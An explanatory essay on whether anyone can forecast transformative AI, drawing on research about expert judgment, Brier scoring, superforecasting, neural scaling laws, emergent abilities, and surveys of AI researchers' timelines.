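# Forecasting transformative AI without relevant experts or reliable precedents

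## What is being forecast, and what makes someone good at forecasting it?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No AI system has yet had an effect on that scale, and estimates of when one will can differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy research organisation RAND that was largely drafted by language models under the researchers' direction, reports that some leaders of AI companies expect human-level systems within one to four years. It also reports that the median answer from AI researchers asked about the full automation of work is 2116. Governments and companies plan around such dates, so it matters whether anyone is qualified to give them.

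Forecasters usually earn trust by having seen many similar cases or by having good records of what happened in them. People forecasting transformative AI have little of either. How much this handicaps them depends on exactly what they are forecasting and on how people become good at forecasting.

### Three different targets

Forecasts that seem to contradict each other often concern different events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats skilled people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it by performance on most economically valuable work. Another group of researchers grades systems on ten domains of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent on that scale and GPT-5 57 per cent.

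High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a higher bar. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, defines it as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

AGI and HLMI are defined by what a machine can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. An AI that automated most scientific research could transform society but fall short of HLMI because it couldn't do plumbing. A company could also build HLMI and keep it in-house for a time, with little visible effect outside. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. After American factories began to adopt electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT reached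 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate gave a 50 per cent chance that HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would arrive by 2047. For the full automation of labour, when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2116. Machines that can do every task could presumably take over every occupation soon afterwards, so the difference between the two events does not obviously explain the 69-year gap.

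Transformative AI is also the hardest of these targets to define. The world economy has grown much faster since 1940 than it did between 1760 and 1840, so someone who reads the definition literally could argue that computers already meet it. Some forecasters substitute a measurable test, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. That makes the forecast easier to check but leaves out changes that would matter enormously without showing up in growth figures.

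### How to score a forecaster

Suppose a city wants to know whether its new metro line will open on time. Engineers can study the tunnels, the contracts and the budget. This is the inside view, which forecasts from the causes at work in the particular case. Or they can take the outside view and look at comparable lines elsewhere. Those lines form a reference class, and the share of them that opened late is the base rate. If 14 of 20 opened late, the base rate of delay is 70 per cent. If only two of the five lines built by the same contractor opened late, that narrower reference class gives 40 per cent. These percentages don't show which class is the right one, and choosing becomes especially hard when nothing quite like the event has happened before.

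One way to check forecasts is to measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70 per cent of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster considers 70 per cent likely should occur. But a person can be well calibrated by quoting the base rate every time, so a useful forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that will happen than to events that will not.

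The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines the two. For each yes-or-no question, take the stated probability *p* and subtract the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all questions:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. (Some tournaments add up the errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) Suppose three forecasters answer the same ten questions, and five turn out "yes".

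| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Sum of squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% on all ten | 10 × 0.25 = 2.50 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% on five, of which four happen; 20% on five, of which one happens | 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.60 | 0.16 |
| Cleo | The same as Ben, but 100% for 80% and 0% for 20% | 8 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.00 | 0.20 |

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ana cannot distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Cleo can distinguish them as well as Ben does, and scores worse than him only because she is overconfident. If an event's true probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term, here 0.16, is the uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The first is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, which for Cleo is 0.2², or 0.04. Forecasters therefore do best, on average, by stating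 the probability they believe.

Measuring forecasting skill takes many questions, because a single outcome can't show whether a bad score came from bad judgment or bad luck. Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 and another gives it 60 per cent. If it arrives, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, where lower is better. Yet the first forecaster may have been exactly right, since events with a 20 per cent chance happen one time in five.

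### When experience produces good judgment

Many professionals never receive a Brier score, but some still have very good judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein asked which ones deserve trust. The two psychologists had started with opposing views of expert intuition. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who often found a workable plan without comparing alternatives. Daniel Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army as a young man, and felt sure he could tell how each would do. He remained confident even after feedback from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

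They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that sound intuition requires an environment with regularities, meaning cues that reliably go with what happens next. It also requires an opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building usually shows signs before it collapses, and a commander who has attended hundreds of fires has had the chance to learn them. A stock trader gets plenty of practice but has few cues worth learning, since the price already reflects any public information that would help.

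People can become skilled even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker players face luck in every hand and still improve, because good bets pay off over many hands. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself. Larrick and Feiler connect the two requirements in their handbook chapter *Expertise in Decision Making*, where they argue that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

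Evidence from the professions fits this account. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. The review found expertise among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. The first group benefits from predictable outcomes, good feedback and subjects that don't change while the expert examines them. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be excellent with accounts receivable but much weaker at detecting fraud.

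Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. It is a likely source of overconfidence, because people bring the confidence they earned on one task to another where they have no skill, and neither they nor their audience can easily see where the skill ends. People who build AI systems get quick feedback on that work, but their real success at it does not by itself show that they can predict the future of AI.

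Weather forecasters work in favourable conditions. A forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day gets 365 results a year and learns of each miss within hours. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, place weather forecasters among the best calibrated professions researchers have studied. Much of their success comes from the task. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate, and that differences between tasks were much greater than those between forecasters.

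Even these forecasters lose their skill when they look too far ahead. When Gardner and Tetlock wrote, they put the limit at about a week. They also recount how the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a young army statistician in the Second World War, found that month-long weather forecasts were worthless and warned his superiors. The reply was that the commanding general knew this, but "he needs them for planning purposes".

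Someone who says in 2026 that transformative AI has an even chance of arriving by 2050 may wait 24 years for a single result, while a weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day will get more than 8,700 results in that time.

### Political experts and superforecasters

Political forecasting lies somewhere between the two, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock has tested it more thoroughly than anyone. Starting in the 1980s, he asked economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts to put probabilities on events such as elections, wars and changes in growth. *The Guessing Game*, a WNYC Studios radio programme about the study, counts 284 experts and more than 82,000 predictions, while Gardner and Tetlock count about 28,000 predictions. The larger figure probably counts each outcome separately, since participants typically divided their probability among three possible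 outcomes.

The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than everyone. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's summary of the resulting book, points out that neither years of experience nor forecasting in one's own field made a clear difference. Subject knowledge raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

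The experts in Tetlock's study clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so the study doesn't prove that experts know nothing, though people often cite it as proof. The economist Bryan Caplan also objects that Tetlock left out the easy questions on which knowledge would have shown, so nobody could lose points by predicting, for example, growth of a million per cent. The participants were also filling in a questionnaire and probably didn't build a model for each answer. Collins accepts some of this defence but thinks the fair comparison is with the simple extrapolation rule, against which the experts still do badly.

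Style of thinking did separate better forecasters from worse ones. Tetlock borrowed the names "hedgehogs" for people who explained everything through one big idea and "foxes" for people who drew on many sources and hedged. Foxes were modestly more accurate and learned more from surprises. After an unexpected result, they moved their beliefs about 59 per cent as far as the laws of probability required, compared with 19 per cent for hedgehogs. But hedgehogs' mistakes partly cancelled out, so the average of all their forecasts was more accurate than 95 per cent of individual hedgehogs.

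Tetlock then asked whether forecasters could do better under better conditions. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament among five teams. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, planned to recruit 2,400 volunteers, have them work in different ways, and combine their forecasts statistically. It won the tournament. The most accurate volunteers, roughly the top 2 per cent, became known as superforecasters, and most of them stayed well ahead in later years, which luck alone would not explain. Few were specialists in the subjects they forecast, and careful thinking, frequent updating and teamwork seem to have mattered more than credentials. Tetlock and Gardner observe in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* that famous commentators have little reason to enter such a contest, since everyone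 expects them to win and they would gain nothing by winning.

The tournament gave its forecasters much of what Kahneman and Klein ask for: hundreds of precise questions to learn from and regular scores. But most of the questions closed within a year. The results show that skill at forecasting months ahead exists and can be improved, but they provide very little evidence about forecasting decades ahead.

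There is little evidence on how accurate longer-range forecasts are. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that little can be learned from them. Many were too vague to judge, others couldn't be checked for lack of data, and few came with stated probabilities.

Specialists can sometimes forecast better than generalists even over long periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes to national borders. Kahneman and Klein had treated long-term political forecasting as close to impossible,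 partly because of Tetlock's earlier work. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, argues that the findings undercut the common view that specialists in world politics can hardly beat well-informed generalists. But the researchers chose slow-moving subjects in which change is rare, and they could compare many countries. Perhaps specialists did well on nuclear weapons because a weapons programme takes years and leaves evidence that they know how to interpret.

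### Transformative AI under the same conditions

By these standards, transformative AI is close to a worst case for forecasters. It has never happened before. The agricultural and industrial revolutions illustrate the scale of change the term refers to, but they are only two events, neither involved AI, and nobody made scorable forecasts of them. Forecasters may wait decades to learn whether they were right about the main question, and by then the skill of forecasting it will be mostly useless.

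The causes of progress are also changing. Computing power and investment now drive AI progress on a scale that early researchers never had, so a forecaster who learned how fast the field moved in the 1990s learned it under different conditions. If AI systems take over much of AI research, the pace will depend partly on the systems themselves, a cause absent from most of the historical record.

Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, whereas serious forecasts of AI rest on explicit models and data, but models have requirements too. Kahneman and Klein list several for replacing human judgment with a prediction formula, including an outcome that can be measured reliably, a body of similar cases, and a low risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. Transformative AI has no body of similar cases, and it is doubtful that it meets the other two requirements. Forecasters can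 practise on nearer questions about AI, such as next year's test results, and tournaments score their answers. But as Sarma and colleagues caution, it is uncertain whether skill at those questions carries over to an unprecedented event.

This leads to two claims. The first is that nobody has the relevant expertise, because no group, whether AI researchers, economists or superforecasters, has had the practice and feedback needed to judge the date much better than anyone else. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, makes a version of this claim in *AI Timelines*. He argues that no field of experts is devoted to the question, which draws on subjects from neuroscience to economic history. The second claim is that historical data is misleading, because past trends, past technologies and humanity's long survival come from conditions that transformative AI would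 change.

Either claim could be true without the other, but the situation is serious only if both are true. In Tetlock's first study, a mechanical rule that extrapolated recent trends did slightly better than the experts, so a lack of expertise would matter less if the trends in AI were dependable. People who understood the causes of AI progress well enough might also be able to forecast it without precedents.

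People may know useful things about an event even if nobody knows when it will happen. Seismologists cannot give the day of the next large earthquake, and Gardner and Tetlock doubt that they ever will, but they can say which regions are at risk and roughly how often earthquakes strike there. New Zealand built for earthquakes without knowing when one would come, and the one that struck Christchurch in 2011 killed fewer than 200 people. A somewhat larger earthquake the year before in Haiti, where buildings had no such protection, killed hundreds of thousands by Gardner and Tetlock's count.

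Forecasts of AI can be similarly modest. Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. These probabilities barely narrow down the year, but anyone who accepted them would have to take seriously the possibility that the change comes within a normal career. Seismologists, however, get their probabilities by counting past earthquakes. Transformative AI has never arrived before, so even a vague forecast of it needs other evidence.

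## Does expertise in computer science tell you how fast AI will advance?

AI researchers know AI systems better than anyone else, but knowing how to build one system doesn't tell them what the next one will be able to do. Much of what determines how fast AI advances also lies outside computer science.

### Programs that nobody wrote

A conventional program does what a programmer specified. Someone who writes payroll software decides how it will treat overtime, so they can say what it will do before it first runs. If it gets overtime wrong, another programmer can find the faulty line.

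Engineers make a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, in a different way. They choose a structure with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. For a language model, they have the network guess the next word in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right words more likely. Nobody writes rules for translation or arithmetic, but the finished network can do some of both, and the engineers test it to find out how much.

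OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, gives the model's results on a range of human exams for which it had no specific training. GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, where the previous model had scored in the bottom 10 per cent. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, it ranked below 95 per cent of the human competitors. An engineer could not have predicted from the training code that the model would do well on the bar exam and badly in programming contests.

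Some abilities also stay hidden until someone finds the right way to prompt for them. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that having models write out their intermediate steps before answering a question beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. A researcher who had tried the technique on a small model would have reasonably concluded that it was useless. They add that probably nobody knows every task that existing models can do.

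Forecasters have to judge AI systems that don't exist yet and that engineers therefore can't test. Testing is still a respectable way to learn about things that do exist, and medicine depends on it.

### The bitter lesson

The history of the field also gives some reason to doubt that researchers know which kinds of system are worth building. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on training machines by reward, argues that AI researchers have spent decades repeating the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps for a while, but then a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes the program. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling price of computing. Researchers work as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed, but it grows massively over a period only slightly longer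 than a typical research project.

Sutton's first case is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching deeply through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game. Sutton describes them as bad losers who complained that people did not play by brute force. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.

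In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a speech recognition competition. Statistical models that needed more computation beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers long designed detectors for edges and simple shapes by hand, until neural networks that learned their own detectors did much better.

The chess case gives the most reason to doubt experts' forecasts. The people who knew the most about computer chess misjudged which approach would win, partly because their understanding of chess misled them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's lesson and argues that, as computation grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, though they will still benefit from building one for that task alone.

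Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the designers of the networks behind the success in vision had built in a human insight, that an object stays the same object wherever it appears in the picture. In his view, researchers had moved human ingenuity into designing networks and preparing training data rather than removing it from AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that Sutton took his cases from closed-ended problems such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended.

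Both objections do more to weaken Sutton's advice on how to build AI than to restore confidence in researchers' foresight. If human insight still matters but where it matters keeps changing, it remains hard to predict which insights will count. Language models have also somewhat weakened Marcus's objection, because ordinary language is about as open-ended as a subject can be.

Brooks also predicted that the approach would be unsustainable, because only very large companies could afford the computation and chips were improving more slowly than before. He was right that the cost would shut out most universities, but large companies kept paying. According to Wei and colleagues' figures, Google used about eight times as much computation to train its 2022 language model PaLM as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 two years earlier.

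There is less evidence for the lesson than its fame suggests. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general models, notes that Sutton's argument is purely historical and that both sides have relied mostly on assertion and isolated demonstrations. One of the few direct tests is *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which compared researchers' hand-tuned rules of thumb with solutions the system learned. The learned solutions did about as well, even on the tasks the rules were made for, and seemed to carry over better to new ones. One exception was a simple rule limiting the size of rewards, which did better than the learned solution on several games.

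Sutton's lesson also does not include a timeline. Someone who fully understood it in 1997 would have expected search and learning to master Go eventually, but could not have known it would take twenty years.

### Predicting the average error

Less than a year after Sutton's essay, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) quantified the benefits of scale in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models of different sizes and used a measure called the loss to assess how well each predicted text it had not seen. The loss on each word, or piece of a word, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. A model that gave the right word a 50 per cent chance has a loss of 0.69 on that word, and one that gave it 25 per cent has a loss of 1.39. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is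 better.

The loss fell along a remarkably regular curve called a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and N_c and α are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. They found α to be about 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5 per cent (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95), provided the model has enough data and training. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and for computation. The exponent for computation is about 0.05, so ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much.

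No model could predict every word that people write, so later versions of the curve level off at an error above zero. OpenAI used the form L(C) = aC^b + c, in which L is the error, C is computation, b is negative, and c is the error that would remain however much computation a developer used. The constants vary with the data and the training method, so the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents scaling laws as local descriptions of what researchers have measured, not as universal theorems.

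Within those limits, the laws can work very well, and few technologies have anything comparable. OpenAI, for example, accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computation.

But loss is an average, and it can obscure almost everything people want to know. A model that suddenly learned to multiply would get better at predicting only a tiny share of the words in a typical text, so its loss would barely change. To forecast a skill, forecasters have to link it to the loss, which only sometimes works.

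Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how often it would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. According to OpenAI's report, the company set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The predictions were accurate for most of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

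The other example is Hindsight Neglect, a test in which models judge whether a bet was worth taking. In each case, a good bet happened to lose or a bad one happened to win. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, apparently because they judged the bets by their results. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so anyone who had extrapolated from the earlier models would have wrongly expected it to do badly.

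OpenAI could make its successful forecast only for problems that its small models sometimes solved, given enough attempts. When small models never solve a problem, there is no success rate to extrapolate, and such problems often require the abilities that forecasters of transformative AI most want to know about.

### Do new abilities really appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One of their examples is adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero as their training computation grew many times over, and then the version with 13 billion parameters did far better. If important abilities generally arrive like this, it is hard to predict from small models what large ones will do.

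In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose an addition problem has a five-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of getting credit is that probability to the fifth power.

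| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The model improves steadily in the first column, but a plot of the second column alone would show almost no change and then a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, the improvement looked smooth and predictable.

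Wei and colleagues had already noticed that strict marking can hide gradual gains. On six tasks with apparent jumps in score, they found that the models' loss improved smoothly while the score stayed flat. But they could not use this improvement to predict how large a model would have to be before the score rose.

Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams using the probability each model gave to the correct answer, and then using the Brier score. On both measures, performance stayed flat until the model's training loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models of the same kind trained with different random seeds, which set details such as the starting parameters. On an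 addition task, the models fell into two clusters, one much better than the other, even on a continuous measure of error. For tasks like this, someone who knew the exact training method would still not know which cluster the next model would join.

Some of the dispute is therefore about scoring, but probably not all of it. The dispute also matters less to forecasters than it first appears, because a model's usefulness can jump even when the underlying skill grows smoothly. A company that wants correct accounts gets little benefit from a model that gets four digits out of five right. A smooth measure helps only if someone chooses it beforehand and knows what level is good enough. The threshold in training loss has the same drawback, because researchers find it by watching a model cross it.

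Forecasting methods are improving. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports a method that predicted when an ability would appear during training and passed three blind tests. The ability involved induction heads, small mechanisms in a network that continue patterns from earlier in a text, and researchers already knew what tends to come before them. Most abilities that cause concern have no known early sign. Developers also train each of their largest models only once, so they have no other run to compare it with. According to the paper, the method is not yet established for such models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable jumps in ability are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to foresee.

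### Chips, money and electricity

In their work on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape, such as its depth compared with its width, made very little difference within a wide range. Its size, its data and the computation used to train it mattered far more. If so, the pace of AI depends heavily on how much computation developers can get, which depends on chip factories, investors and power stations. An expert in neural networks can say roughly how a hundredfold increase in computation would change the loss, but has no special knowledge of whether anyone will pay for it or whether the grid can supply the power.

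Karnofsky lists the questions that go into a forecast of transformative AI and the fields that study them. Comparing AI models with brains takes neuroscience, and comparing them with animals takes ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Estimating the cost of training a very large model takes knowledge of AI and some curve-fitting. Whether AI could cause explosive economic growth is a question for growth economists and economic historians. Historians can study how earlier predictions about AI turned out, and philosophers and probability theorists can study what to expect when there is hardly any information. AI researchers can help answer several of these questions, but no job or qualification covers them all.

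He compares relying only on AI researchers for these forecasts to relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. People at these companies know a lot about their own technology, and a good forecast would use that knowledge. But the future climate also depends on governments, consumers and the atmosphere, and their work doesn't give them practice at predicting those.

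AI companies have some advantage in forecasting the pace of AI progress because their own decisions help set it. A company that has ordered chips and reserved electricity for a data centre knows things about its computing power in two years' time that an academic economist could not work out. But this is knowledge of the company's plans, so its finance director may have more of it than its scientists.

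A team can forecast AI progress even though it involves several fields, because its members can combine what they know. Weather forecasters similarly rely on satellites that other people build. Karnofsky's organisation had machine-learning researchers review its report on training costs and economists review its report on growth. But without past results, it is hard to know how much weight to give each member's judgment.

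### Rutherford and the specialists who were right

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from splitting atoms was talking moonshine. Nine years later a team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. People often tell this story to show that experts can't predict advances in their own field.

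The Rutherford story shows how that can happen, but not how often. People repeat it because Rutherford was famous and wrong, and they rarely tell stories about the physicists who correctly dismissed perpetual motion machines. Leo Szilard, who saw what Rutherford had missed, was also a physicist. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction soon after reading about Rutherford's speech. Sutton's four cases have a similar weakness because he chose them to fit his lesson. Stories about overexcited AI pioneers deserve the same suspicion. One of the reports that Karnofsky relies on found that hype about AI probably peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how much hype the best-known predictions contained. To measure how well experts foresee things, researchers need a full list of forecasts, including the unremarkable ones that came true.

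Some specialists, however, did foresee what scale would achieve. The largest model that Kaplan and colleagues trained for their main results had 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that larger models would perform better and learn more from each example, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released later in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, showed that they were broadly right. Their view came from experiments that outsiders could not have run or even thought of. It would be unfair to pick out these specialists merely because events proved them right, just as it is unfair to pick out Rutherford. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's coding score is better evidence, because the company registered it in advance and it could easily have failed.

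Technical knowledge also protects people from bad arguments. A specialist looking at a straight line on a scaling chart will notice that the axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along the bottom takes ten times the resources of the one before. Someone without that knowledge may think that each further gain takes the same resources as the last. When a model passes an exam, a specialist will ask whether its training data contained the questions. A forecaster who didn't know to ask could easily mistake memorized answers for ability. OpenAI checked GPT-4's exams for this problem and, where it affected the score, reported the lower one. It also found that parts of another test had accidentally been included in the training data, and discarded those results.

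Specialists who are right about the trend can still be wrong about the details. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its creators, including Tom Brown, who had also worked on the scaling laws, suspected the network's design and suggested a different one. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM later beat guessing without the major design changes GPT-3's creators had suggested, simply because it was much larger.

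Specialists' strongest forecasts have been conditional. Given the amount of computation used to train a model, they can predict its loss, and perhaps its score on a familiar kind of test. This fits with domain experts' apparent edge on questions about AI benchmarks. Forecasting a date for transformative AI also requires predicting how much computation money will buy and how test scores will translate into effects on society. Expertise in neural networks helps much less with either prediction.

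### What company researchers know

Kaplan and colleagues published their equations, constants and training details. Three years later, OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware, training computation, data or training method, citing competition and safety. A few companies now hold much of the best evidence about progress in AI. An able computer scientist at a university may know less about the leading systems than a junior employee of the company that makes them. Surveys of people who publish at conferences may also miss employees who no longer publish.

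Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, give a rare view of how the two groups' opinions differ. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers about whether AI could take over AI research, and whether this would lead to ever faster progress. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

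Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a whole field. All the company researchers had thought about these scenarios, and they described regular discussions at work, encouraged by leadership. Some academics had hardly considered them, and one said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

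Most participants expected the information gap to grow. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most advanced research systems increasingly to themselves. The detailed results count only the 20 people who gave a clear answer about whether companies would release such systems. Half of them expected the systems to stay internal, and a fifth expected public release. Participants mainly expected secrecy because companies would want to keep an advantage over competitors and save scarce computing power for their own research. Those who expected release pointed to the need for revenue, and one startup founder said the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year.

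These interviews can't show what AI researchers in general think. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations. One researcher developed the categories alone, and an AI model then helped sort the participants' answers into some of them. The field has also changed since the summer of 2025. But a small sample can still be useful for understanding why people hold their views, which was the researchers' aim.

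One explanation for the split is that company researchers know more. A former employee said that people inside the companies remember what the systems could do two and four years earlier, and remember all the arguments that progress would stop, which turned out to be false. It is reasonable to learn from this experience, and outsiders have less of it. But people who have watched several predictions of a slowdown fail may be slow to recognise a real one.

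Another explanation is that the companies attract and reward people who already expect rapid progress. Participants mentioned that such people tend to leave universities for the companies. More sceptical participants added that companies answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Employees who own shares would also gain if investors believed such claims. None of this requires anyone to lie, because people who disagree with their employer's plans can leave, and those who remain will find that their colleagues mostly share their views.

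Academics have incentives too. A professor in the study said that scepticism is part of academic culture, and that people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Decades of broken promises about AI have made caution respectable, and an academic probably risks less embarrassment by wrongly predicting slow progress than by wrongly predicting a revolution. The two groups' biases may therefore push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they are equally strong, so averaging the groups' forecasts would not reliably give the right answer.

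It makes more sense to ask what each claim rests on. If a company researcher says that an unreleased model can complete a certain task, they have evidence that outsiders lack, and others can check the claim if the model is released. If the same person says that AI will transform the economy within five years, most of the claim depends on things the company has no private information about. Claims that could hurt the speaker's finances or reputation deserve more weight than claims that help to raise funds. Former employees are useful witnesses because they have worked inside the companies and have less to gain, although some may still own shares. The four in this study had mixed views about how clear the path was. This hints that access alone does not produce the confidence found inside the companies, but four people are far too few to settle the question.

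Insiders also have less of an advantage the further ahead they forecast. Someone who has spent a month using an unreleased model may know roughly what the public will have next spring, but that helps very little in predicting AI in 2045.

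## What do surveys of AI researchers reveal about their foresight?

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of the dates they gave have passed. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of 257 published predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each dated prediction to a single year and compared those made by AI experts with those made by journalists, writers and other amateurs.

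The two groups made similar predictions. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date they were made, and the predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

This result is easy to overstate. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so nobody could know which were accurate, yet the news site BreezyScroll reports that a 2012 study, apparently this one, found experts' long-term predictions no more accurate than public opinion. Experts and amateurs may also have agreed because amateurs repeated what they had read experts say. People who publish a date for human-level AI aren't typical either, since a researcher who has no idea when it will come has little reason to write an article about it.

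### Four rounds of one survey

A survey can reach researchers who would never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has run four surveys with nearly identical questions. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

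| Round | Researchers analysed | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2022 survey's forecast for HLMI as 2060 rather than 2059. Either way, researchers thought in 2016 that HLMI was 45 years away, and in 2024 that it was 18 years away.

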